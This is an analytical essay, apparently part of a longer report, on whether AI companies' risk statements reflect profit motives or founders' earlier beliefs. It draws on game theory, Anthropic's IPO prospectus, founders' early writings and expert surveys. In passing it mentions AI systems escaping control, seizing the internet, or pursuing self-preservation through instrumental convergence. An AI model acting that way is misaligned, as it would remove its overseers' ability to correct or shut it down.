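Often one company builds a model and another offers it to the public, so how they share the losses from any harm depends partly on the deal they make. Tsoy (2026) analyzes this using game theory in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper's scenario, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's doesn't.

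Each side maximizes its own profit:

provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending

firm's profit = sales − production costs − cost of accidents − access fee − firm's safety spending

The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
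4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety training requires data. If the provider collects *n* units and a firm adds *k* of its own, the firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, *b* is how much preventable accidents cost the firm, and β is how quickly more data reduces those accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than the agency's own data would.

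The provider loses nothing when an accident happens, but it can charge the firms more for a safer model because the model is worth more to them. It may still invest too little in safety, because it has to spend the money before bargaining, which leaves it only part of the extra value. Suppose the provider gets half the gain from each deal, the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some training themselves, and ρ is one half. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the combined profits of everyone involved. The firms would gain by paying jointly for more data, but each negotiates separately.

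Competition, however, pushes the firms to invest more in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to invest. With five firms whose services are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit. That can still be too little once the benefits to consumers are counted, and in this example it is slightly too little.

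This result supports the pessimistic view less than it first seems to. As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, and the chatbot ends up just as safe. The provider's underinvestment wastes money, because several firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. The provider affects the final level of safety only when it does so much safety training that the firms add none.

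Firms in the model invest in safety only because accidents are assumed to cost them money. If accidents cost them nothing (*b* is zero), nobody invests in safety. Critics worry most about this case, in which the victims are bystanders who never sue or nobody traces the harm to the product. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the fixed order of moves rules out a race to release first. In an extension with several providers, competition lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, a result that might not hold if providers were racing.

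The model also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents, but making it liable wouldn't necessarily improve safety. If a regulator moved part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and safety would stay the same. New liability on top of the old would increase investment if training could prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it might reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

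### AI companies as ordinary companies

Some critics think outsiders are wrong to treat these companies as research institutions with a public mission. *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word "labs" makes profit-seeking corporations sound harmless. Robert Armstrong argued in the Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* in April 2026 that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time." Armstrong is sure that Anthropic's Dario Amodei sincerely wants to steer AI away from bad outcomes, but considers this irrelevant because investors will replace executives who are too cautious. That would be selection, since cautious executives would lose their posts without anyone changing their mind.

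*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) applies similar reasoning to whole companies. Advanced models need so much computing power that only large technology companies and investors can pay for it, and they won't back a company that might withhold a finished model for altruistic reasons. A company that starts out caring about safety therefore has to behave like the others or fall behind. According to the post, technical safety research is an exception because it often improves the product as well, and conflict is likely mainly over outside rules that could force a company to do something unprofitable.

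OpenAI's history supports this argument. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within days. The board had formal power over the company but could not use it against the wishes of staff and investors. Fortune (2026) quotes Fried, a critic of such arrangements, as saying that "all the board members who cared about safety are gone."

Anthropic's leaders have some room to give up profit for safety, so commercial interest need not win every time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so investors can't simply dismiss a cautious chief executive. The company's need for capital may limit its leaders more than its investors can. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can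 meet only with fast-growing sales or more investment.

The argument also has trouble explaining why companies differ. If profit determined what they said, Meta's AI leaders would not have called fears of extinction "ridiculous" while their counterparts at OpenAI voiced them. The two companies may have had different products to protect, but that explanation depends on how their businesses differ, not just on the fact that both seek profit. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat companies as purely profit-driven only to analyze a worst case. They don't find the assumption plausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling. That conclusion suited their employer, but their main argument, that competition could make AI companies underinvest in safety, did not.

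### When safety pays

Even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to make its products safe. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy a different one, accidents damage the seller's reputation, and victims can sue. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff push companies to act much more strongly than ethics does. Its example is cybersecurity, which grew into a large industry as breaches became expensive.

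This is the best answer to the market-failure argument, and it is a good one for some risks. No business wants a coding agent that deletes its files, so a provider that prevents this will win customers. But the answer holds only where customers can judge how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot check. Competition for customers also does little to protect people who aren't customers. They would have to rely on the courts, and Bengio and colleagues report that it remains unclear how existing law would divide responsibility among the model's developer, the application's developer, the company that deployed it and the user.

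Lawsuits deter the largest harms least, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A severe pandemic would cost trillions of dollars, far more than Anthropic's $131 billion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, damage ten times worse costs it nothing more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this insolvency problem, the race for market dominance and managers' focus on short-term growth as reasons why AI companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular.

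Several AI companies discuss catastrophe more than any other danger, which doesn't fit easily with the view that companies play down harms that fall mostly on others. One possible explanation is that companies can warn about a catastrophe without spending the money or accepting the delays needed to prevent it. If so, the neglect should show up in their budgets and release schedules rather than in their speeches. The other explanation is that the people who run these companies believe the warnings.

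Liability can also discourage companies from speaking openly. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that people who sue it could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The threat of a lawsuit can push a company to avoid writing down what could go wrong, even as it gives the company a reason to make its product safer.

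### Which risks companies should stress and neglect

If Posen's account of armies also applies to AI companies, a company would say less about dangers whose remedy is to sell less or give up control. The market-failure argument also implies that a company will neglect risks whose remedy is to release models later, and stress risks that others cause or that customers will pay to remedy.

| Risk | What the company gains or loses | Prediction |
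|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals, terrorists or hostile states | An outsider takes most of the blame, and the company can offer filters and monitoring | Stress |
| Unreliable output | Business customers bear the cost and will pay for improvement | Stress |
| Loss of control over AI | Warnings about future models threaten no current sales, but warnings about today's do | Stress it for future models, neglect it for current ones |
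| Dependence on AI and loss of skills | Heavy use brings revenue, and the harm is slow | Neglect |
| Persuasion by the product itself | Influence over users is valuable to advertisers | Neglect, except for propaganda by outsiders |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | The remedy is to break up the companies or let others supervise them | Neglect |
| Racing | The remedy is to release models later | Blame rivals and neglect its own part |

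A company that sells advertising has a stronger incentive to neglect the risks of persuasion and dependence, because more time spent with its chatbot means more chances to show ads. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, estimates that at least 90 percent of OpenAI's users don't pay, and says the company sells ads partly to cover the cost of serving them.

An organizational frame could lead a company to neglect users' dependence on chatbots even if nobody gained from the neglect. Tests before release take days or weeks, whereas people may take years to lose a skill, so the tests could miss the loss. Companies' own records could help show whether the frame or commercial interest explains the neglect. Bengio and colleagues note that outside researchers have limited access to data on how people use chatbots, but the companies have it. If a company analyzes months of usage data to increase sales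 but never uses it to study dependence, a shortage of suitable measurements doesn't explain the neglect.

The prediction about racing is the hardest to state fairly because a company's interests conflict. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, pointed out that the recklessness of each AI developer endangers the employees of the others. A company therefore has reason both to race and to complain about racing. OpenAI expressed concern early, in its charter, about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). General talk of racing therefore shouldn't count for or against the view, but a company saying that its own releases make others hurry would count against it.

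### A first check: Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that tells investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's, filed in October 2026, has 69,800 words on risk, which *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's prospectus therefore gives a rough indication of which risks a company leaves out even when trying to be thorough.

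The evidence for this view is mixed. As it predicts, Chakravorti found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and the loss of skills not at all. Anthropic also presents the AI race mainly as one it might lose. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company says that rivals will beat it unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. But Anthropic does list lost jobs, rogue agents and the concentration of power in its industry, which it would have wanted to avoid mentioning if the view were right.

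Chakravorti also objects that Anthropic lists these harms only as possible costs to itself. This is weaker evidence that the company plays down risks, because a prospectus is meant to describe costs to shareholders. Chakravorti, who keeps a public register of AI harms, would like the company to publish a second document about harms to everyone else.

The passages on extinction are a problem for both views. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that hid the dangers of its own products would be unlikely to disclose this. But Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, thinks that Anthropic mentions it only briefly and plays it down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction attracted investors, as the sales-pitch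 view holds, Anthropic would have had good reason to discuss it at length. Lawyers shape the wording of such documents, so the cautious tone may be poor evidence of what the company's leaders believe. It does suggest that neither the leaders nor the lawyers expected the subject to attract investors.

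## The view that beliefs about risk came before the companies

One view is that several founders of AI companies feared AI before they had anything to sell, and started their companies because of that fear. The rival explanation, that the companies' statements reflect what they stand to gain, is shared by critics who say the companies exaggerate danger and critics who say they play it down.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for this view in October 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about profit "clearly false" for three reasons:

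- AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside.
- The companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies, and often before they worked in the industry.
- Any plot to profit from such warnings would be "incredibly dumb."

Alexander's evidence from outside experts shows that people can fear AI without profiting from it, but not that any particular executive is sincere. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Statements made against the speaker's interest are better evidence of sincerity than convenient ones. Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton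 as unaffiliated, which is questionable because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio is a better example, because he was a university professor both before and after he became alarmed that year.

The argument that a plot would be bad business is weaker. Warnings invite lawsuits and bans, but companies sometimes follow foolish plans. Warnings also attract staff and money from people who share the fear. When researchers left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first, prominent people in the AI safety community recommended that engineers apply, and wealthy allies invested. A company that dismissed the danger would have had more trouble attracting those engineers and investors.

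That leaves the argument from earlier warnings, which matters most here and is the easiest to check.

### What the founders said beforehand

Shane Legg's record goes back furthest. On Halloween 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg gave a talk on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people in London. The last of his 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, thought this scenario deserved more attention than the rest of the talk. In 2011, after co-founding DeepMind, Legg called AI the number one risk of the century.

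Elon Musk funded research on AI risk before OpenAI launched. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which appeared four months before the launch, records that he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for this research. A gift of that size is stronger evidence of his concern than a speech would be.

In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, Sam Altman wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He explained that such a machine need not be evil and might wipe people out simply because it was pursuing some other goal and did not care about them. In a companion post, he asked for a new US agency to regulate the technology. He made this proposal before OpenAI existed, which counts against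 the theory that he invented the idea of an AI regulator to protect the company.

But Altman did not stay an outsider for long. On May 25, 2015, he emailed Musk about building AI before Google did. Defenders of his sincerity sometimes quote his remark to a conference audience that spring that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. Galef (2015) reported the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* on June 6, by which time Altman was already thinking about starting a lab. The earlier blog post is therefore much better evidence of his sincerity.

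Alexander's claim fits Dario Amodei least well. Alexander's evidence is a long conversation on October 27, 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had called the meeting to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years. Amodei was already discussing AI risk by then, but he was one of the less worried people present. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI built to maximize the number of smiling faces that ends up covering the universe with them. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, found that class of failure implausible. Amodei also thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety. In MIRI's transcript, he doubts that an AI would necessarily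 be dangerous just because nobody understood how its perceptual systems worked, though he readily agrees that an error in a machine that rewrites itself could corrupt its goals.

By 2017, well before he founded Anthropic, Amodei feared an arms race among AI developers. But he already worked for an AI company, leading OpenAI's small safety team, and his warnings then were not "the exact same" as his later ones.

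The evidence on Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is thinner and mostly dates from after the company was founded. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, also by Alexander, suggests that DeepMind hoped to gather the best AI researchers under leaders who cared about safety, so that they could check their work without racing anyone. Alexander labels this speculative.

The founders also tried to address their fears in OpenAI's rules. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later released, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. A company that talked about danger only for publicity would have had little reason to plan this in private.

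These records show that Legg, Musk and Altman did not invent their fears to promote companies they already ran. The fears may still have led them to the wrong conclusion about what to do, and self-interest may have influenced the companies' later statements.

### "It is dangerous, so we should build it first"

A person can honestly believe in a danger and still reason badly about the remedy. In the May 2015 email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman's fear came before OpenAI, but his conclusion also gave him, an ambitious investor, a reason to start a lab.

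Legg had reached a similar conclusion in 2009. He thought relying on a single, centrally coordinated project to build safe AI would almost certainly fail, and suggested a parent organization that would back several promising teams, like a venture capital firm.

Altman's emails also show him managing the public message. He had drafted a letter calling for regulation, and in June 2015 he suggested to Musk that they hold it back until the lab was under way. According to Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he planned to release it with a line about how starting the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman had called for regulation in public months earlier, so he probably believed what he wrote in the letter, even though he was choosing when to release it and planned to give a misleading explanation.

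Whether building first makes sense depends on how much a careful developer reduces the risk and how much its presence speeds everyone up. In simplified form, joining the race lowers the risk of disaster only if

chance of finishing first × (rival's risk − own risk) > extra risk from racing

Suppose a careless company working alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a careful newcomer would have a 20 percent chance. If the newcomer has an even chance of finishing first, its entry cuts the overall risk to 25 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds 10 points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 35 percent, and the newcomer should have stayed out. Nobody can measure these numbers, so somebody who wants to build AI can easily, without lying, settle on ones that justify doing so.

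*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a current version of the argument. It opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), an approach that asks companies and employees worried about safety to quit building AI now, whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that worry about safety to be as far ahead as possible. They would then stop together, use their lead to study how to make the most advanced systems safe, and release them just before a careless rival caught up. He calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if there is no pause.

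Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's plan sounds wise and reluctant but has the same effect as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves "the good guys" speed up. This seems to me too quick, since Alexander's plan, unlike an open race, includes a stop. But the difference matters only if the companies do stop, and a company that has spent years and billions of dollars getting ahead will have strong reasons to decide that it isn't time yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the builders, who need "a damn good reason" to continue with something that might kill everyone.

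Alexander doesn't run an AI company, so the argument for building first can persuade people who would not profit from it. People inside the companies may still accept it too easily. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, describes how safety researchers at the leading companies kept finding reasons to speed AI up. They argued, for example, that larger language models would make safety research more realistic and that someone else would build the technology anyway, although the "someone else" was often a safety researcher at another company reasoning the same way.

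A third reason concerned "overhangs", stocks of unused computing power that could let AI leap ahead suddenly. The essayist remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would make such a leap less likely. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add computing power and so undercut his argument. The essayist concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, but Altman may have changed his mind or never noticed the contradiction. The essayist is a severe critic writing with hindsight, but also admits to having joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, and such an unflattering admission makes the account somewhat more credible.

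### Which worried people got funding

Starting an AI company takes capital, so investors decide which beliefs about risk companies are founded on. Some investors were worried about AI. GiveWell (2011) published a discussion in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, praised Yudkowsky's work and suggested "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began behaving abnormally. Tallinn later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

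Someone who concluded in 2013 that AI was too dangerous to develop could write books or start a charity, but only someone who thought a careful team should build it could offer investors a return. The people in the 2013 conversation illustrate this, although they are too few to prove it. Yudkowsky, who was more alarmed than Amodei, now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, while Amodei runs one of the largest companies building it. Amodei was worried before his company existed, but so were many people who never founded one, and investors had no reason to choose those who were right about how to respond to the risk.

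Some people anticipated the effect of this funding. After the foundation Good Ventures and the investment firm Founders Fund put $15 million into the AI start-up Vicarious, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* described one of the worst cases as others following with $450 million over ten years. Anthropic alone now holds nearly 300 times that amount in cash.

Selection for certain beliefs continues inside a company after it is founded. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of how Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI developers that might one day work with an international body to prevent an arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei led a faction that put safety first and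 usually lost to Brockman's, which prioritized business. Amodei eventually left. If that is right, the founders' early beliefs are a poor guide to how OpenAI behaved even two years after its launch.

### Whether views changed when positions did

Musk's view of the danger has mostly stayed the same as his job has changed, although it should have shifted if leaders' views follow from their jobs. He was a donor to safety research, then a co-founder of OpenAI, then an outsider who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. By July his preferred remedy had changed from pausing to competing, and he had a rival company, xAI. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other to build superintelligence while both warned that it could wipe out humanity. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk was still calling the danger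 "very significant" in September 2026.

Altman's views on regulation moved more than his views on danger:

| Date | Altman's position | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Head of Y Combinator | A new agency, with required safeguards |
| May 2023 | Head of OpenAI | A new agency to license the most capable models |
| May 2025 | Head of OpenAI | No approval before release |
| June 2026 | Head of OpenAI | Public money for testing, but no required approval |
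| November 2026 | Head of OpenAI | Limits on how far superintelligence can outstrip people |

Altman asked for licensing at a 2023 hearing. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that in 2025 he told senators that making companies get government approval for their models would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) adds that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." He held the same job at both hearings, so a new job can't explain the shift. The party in power had changed, and Congress had become more interested in beating China. His new view suited both OpenAI and his audience. Licensing had also suited his audience in 2023, and his critics said at the time that it suited OpenAI too.

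Altman avoided endorsing required approval even as his warnings grew stronger. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* notes that OpenAI has long supported evaluation and disclosure while resisting rules that would require government approval before a finished model reaches users. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* reported that Altman did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as 10 percent. Then, on the day Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, Altman called for limits on superintelligence while insisting that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Limits on systems that OpenAI doesn't yet sell would do little harm to its business today, so Altman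 could have proposed them out of either worry or calculation.

Amodei's view changed as his position did. He doubted Yudkowsky's scenarios as a postdoc, but Legum reports that in September 2026, as a chief executive, he warned that AI models might be able to seize control of the whole internet within a year. A critic who thinks talk of danger helps companies sell AI would say he had drifted toward the view that suited his company, while one who thinks companies hide danger would say he was speaking against its interest. The simplest explanation is that AI went from barely recognizing objects in photographs in 2013 to breaking into real companies' computers now. Bengio also became more alarmed over the same period without running an AI company, which makes it more likely that Amodei, too, was responding to the evidence.

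### Leaders who were never worried

The view that beliefs came first should also apply to executives who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun belittled fears of extinction when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since left to run his own AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion, and still says he isn't worried. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was already dismissive in 2016, long before the company spent heavily on chatbots. If Altman's early blog post is enough to show that he didn't invent his fear, these records should be enough to show that LeCun and Zuckerberg didn't invent their lack of concern, at least not for the sake of recent products.

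Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so it would lose sales if they all slowed down. His opinion is what we would expect if commercial interests shaped beliefs about risk. Without a clear statement from before the AI boom, it's hard to tell whether he already held it.

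The companies' origins offer another explanation. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI set out to build AI that could match or surpass people. Few people would start such a company unless they thought this possible, and those who thought so in 2010 or 2015 had often read the arguments that it would be dangerous. Meta began as a social network, Nvidia as a maker of graphics chips and Microsoft as a software company, and their leaders rose for reasons unrelated to AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. This selection would make the founders of specialized AI companies more fearful than other technology executives even if neither group adjusted its views for profit.

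The pattern has exceptions. LeCun's start-up also aims at advanced AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction while Nadella was playing down the prospect. Scott and Nadella had the same employer and much the same financial interest, so at least one of them must have formed his view for other reasons.

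## Whether people in AI companies hold different beliefs about risk

Founders and chief executives are few and unusual. Surveys with the same questions for their employees and for outsiders allow a broader version of the missile gap test.

An employee who owns shares in an AI company gains if AI soon becomes very powerful, and would find it uncomfortable to believe that the work endangers everyone. If these interests influence beliefs, employees should expect faster progress than outside experts do and rate the danger lower. Under the sales-pitch view, companies would also talk about rapid progress, but they would exaggerate the danger. Surveys are a poor test of the sales-pitch view because respondents have little reason to advertise when their answers are averaged with those of a group. Surveys are better at detecting motivated reasoning and selection, though they seldom show which of the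 two is responsible.

### Forecasts of progress

The most careful comparison comes from a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The questions are precise enough to check later, and the institute pays more for accurate forecasts, so self-serving answers can cost respondents money. In the first three rounds, for example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030.

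The researchers then compared the groups two at a time on every forecast that implied faster or slower progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the institute concluded that the groups had no discernible differences.

That conclusion is roughly right. At the 5 percent level, chance alone should produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But the comparisons are far from independent, because they come from pairing four groups in six ways on just 68 forecasts, all made by the same people. If the economists who volunteered happen to be cautious, they will look cautious on dozens of questions. If the comparisons were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 4.4, and chance would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred times. An average correlation of only 0.02 between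 the results would raise the standard deviation to about 13, and then 32 would be unremarkable. The count is therefore compatible with no difference between the groups or with a small one.

A more serious problem is who counts as "industry". Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A comparison between those 20 and the 263 experts outside industry would reliably detect only a large difference, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Half of the 408 comparisons don't involve the industry group. The questions were also mostly about how fast AI will advance and spread rather than how dangerous it will be.

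Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They compared forecasts by employees of organizations that build leading models with those of economists, policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them, so knowing that someone works for an AI company would not help much in guessing their forecast. Several of the same researchers ran both projects, so the similar results are weaker evidence than they would be if separate teams had found them.

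### Anthropic's staff and the public

Anthropic's staff expect faster AI progress than the American public does. In August 2026, the company put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

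The researchers also used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth that the answers implied for 2030. The median was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public. Both are more than double the 2.5 percent that Karger and colleagues got by asking people directly, so the model must account for part of the difference. Even so, the staff's answers implied about three times as much growth as the public's.

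This pattern is what we would expect if organizational interest shaped beliefs, but other explanations also fit. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do and about how strongly AI taking over their own work is linked to higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labor market. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Someone who has watched AI take over most of a day's programming may reasonably expect it to take over more. Selection could also produce the gap, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to join Anthropic.

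The general public is also the wrong comparison group for isolating the effect of the employer. Murphy and colleagues found that experts of all kinds expected faster progress than the public did. The public's median forecast was that AI would assist with 10 percent of working hours, while the experts' was 18 percent. Some of the gap between Anthropic's staff and everyone else therefore probably reflects a difference between specialists and laypeople. To isolate the employer's effect, somebody would have to ask AI researchers at universities the same questions.

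None of this shows whether Anthropic's staff are unusually afraid of AI, because a person who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may look forward to it.

### Forecasts of danger

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the same expert panel answered questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median estimates:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
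|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% | – | – |
| The same catastrophe, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% | – | – |

The institute's summary combines all the experts' answers, so it doesn't show whether company employees differ from the rest. A breakdown by employer would test this better than any other survey does, because people inside and outside the companies answered the same questions about danger in the same few weeks. The institute chose the superforecasters for their accuracy and not for their knowledge of AI, yet they thought a serious accident or attack slightly more likely than the experts did, so people evidently don't need a career in AI to expect serious harm from it.

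An older and much larger survey does separate industry from academia. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median researcher in industry and the median academic both gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

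When the survey asked about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful than academics about the benefits but no less worried about the dangers. Their median probability was 12.75 percent for an "extremely good" outcome and 30 percent for one that was good on balance, compared with 10 and 25 percent among academics. The two groups' medians matched for both bad and extremely bad outcomes.

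This is the best evidence that working in industry makes little difference to how people rate the danger, but it has two weaknesses. "Industry" includes every kind of company, so a researcher at a bank may be grouped with one at OpenAI. Respondents also tend to choose round numbers. If many in both groups choose 5 percent, the medians can match even when one group contains more people who are very worried.

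People's estimates differed more by how much they had thought about the question than by where they worked. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median 9 percent chance of extinction, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. (A table in the paper shows a far larger difference, but its figures can't be reconciled with the medians reported for the same question.) Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

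### Safety researchers and everyone else

A smaller survey suggests that a person's specialty matters more than their sector. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in AI to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The averages were:

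| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, as one would expect from their interests. But the difference was only 0.3 points, and with about 18 people in the industry group, it could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and the other two groups was more than five times as large and is very unlikely to be a chance result, even with only about ten safety researchers. People in industry were also slightly less confident than academics that people could always turn off a dangerous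 AI.

Field attributes the differences in concern about AI risk to how familiar respondents were with safety concepts. About 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain the basic concepts better.

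That may help, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which selects people who want to work on these risks. The work people do in an organization may also shape how they think about risk, because an engineer who fixes faults in existing systems can go years without needing the concept of instrumental convergence. All of these explanations could hold even if no one profits from what they believe.

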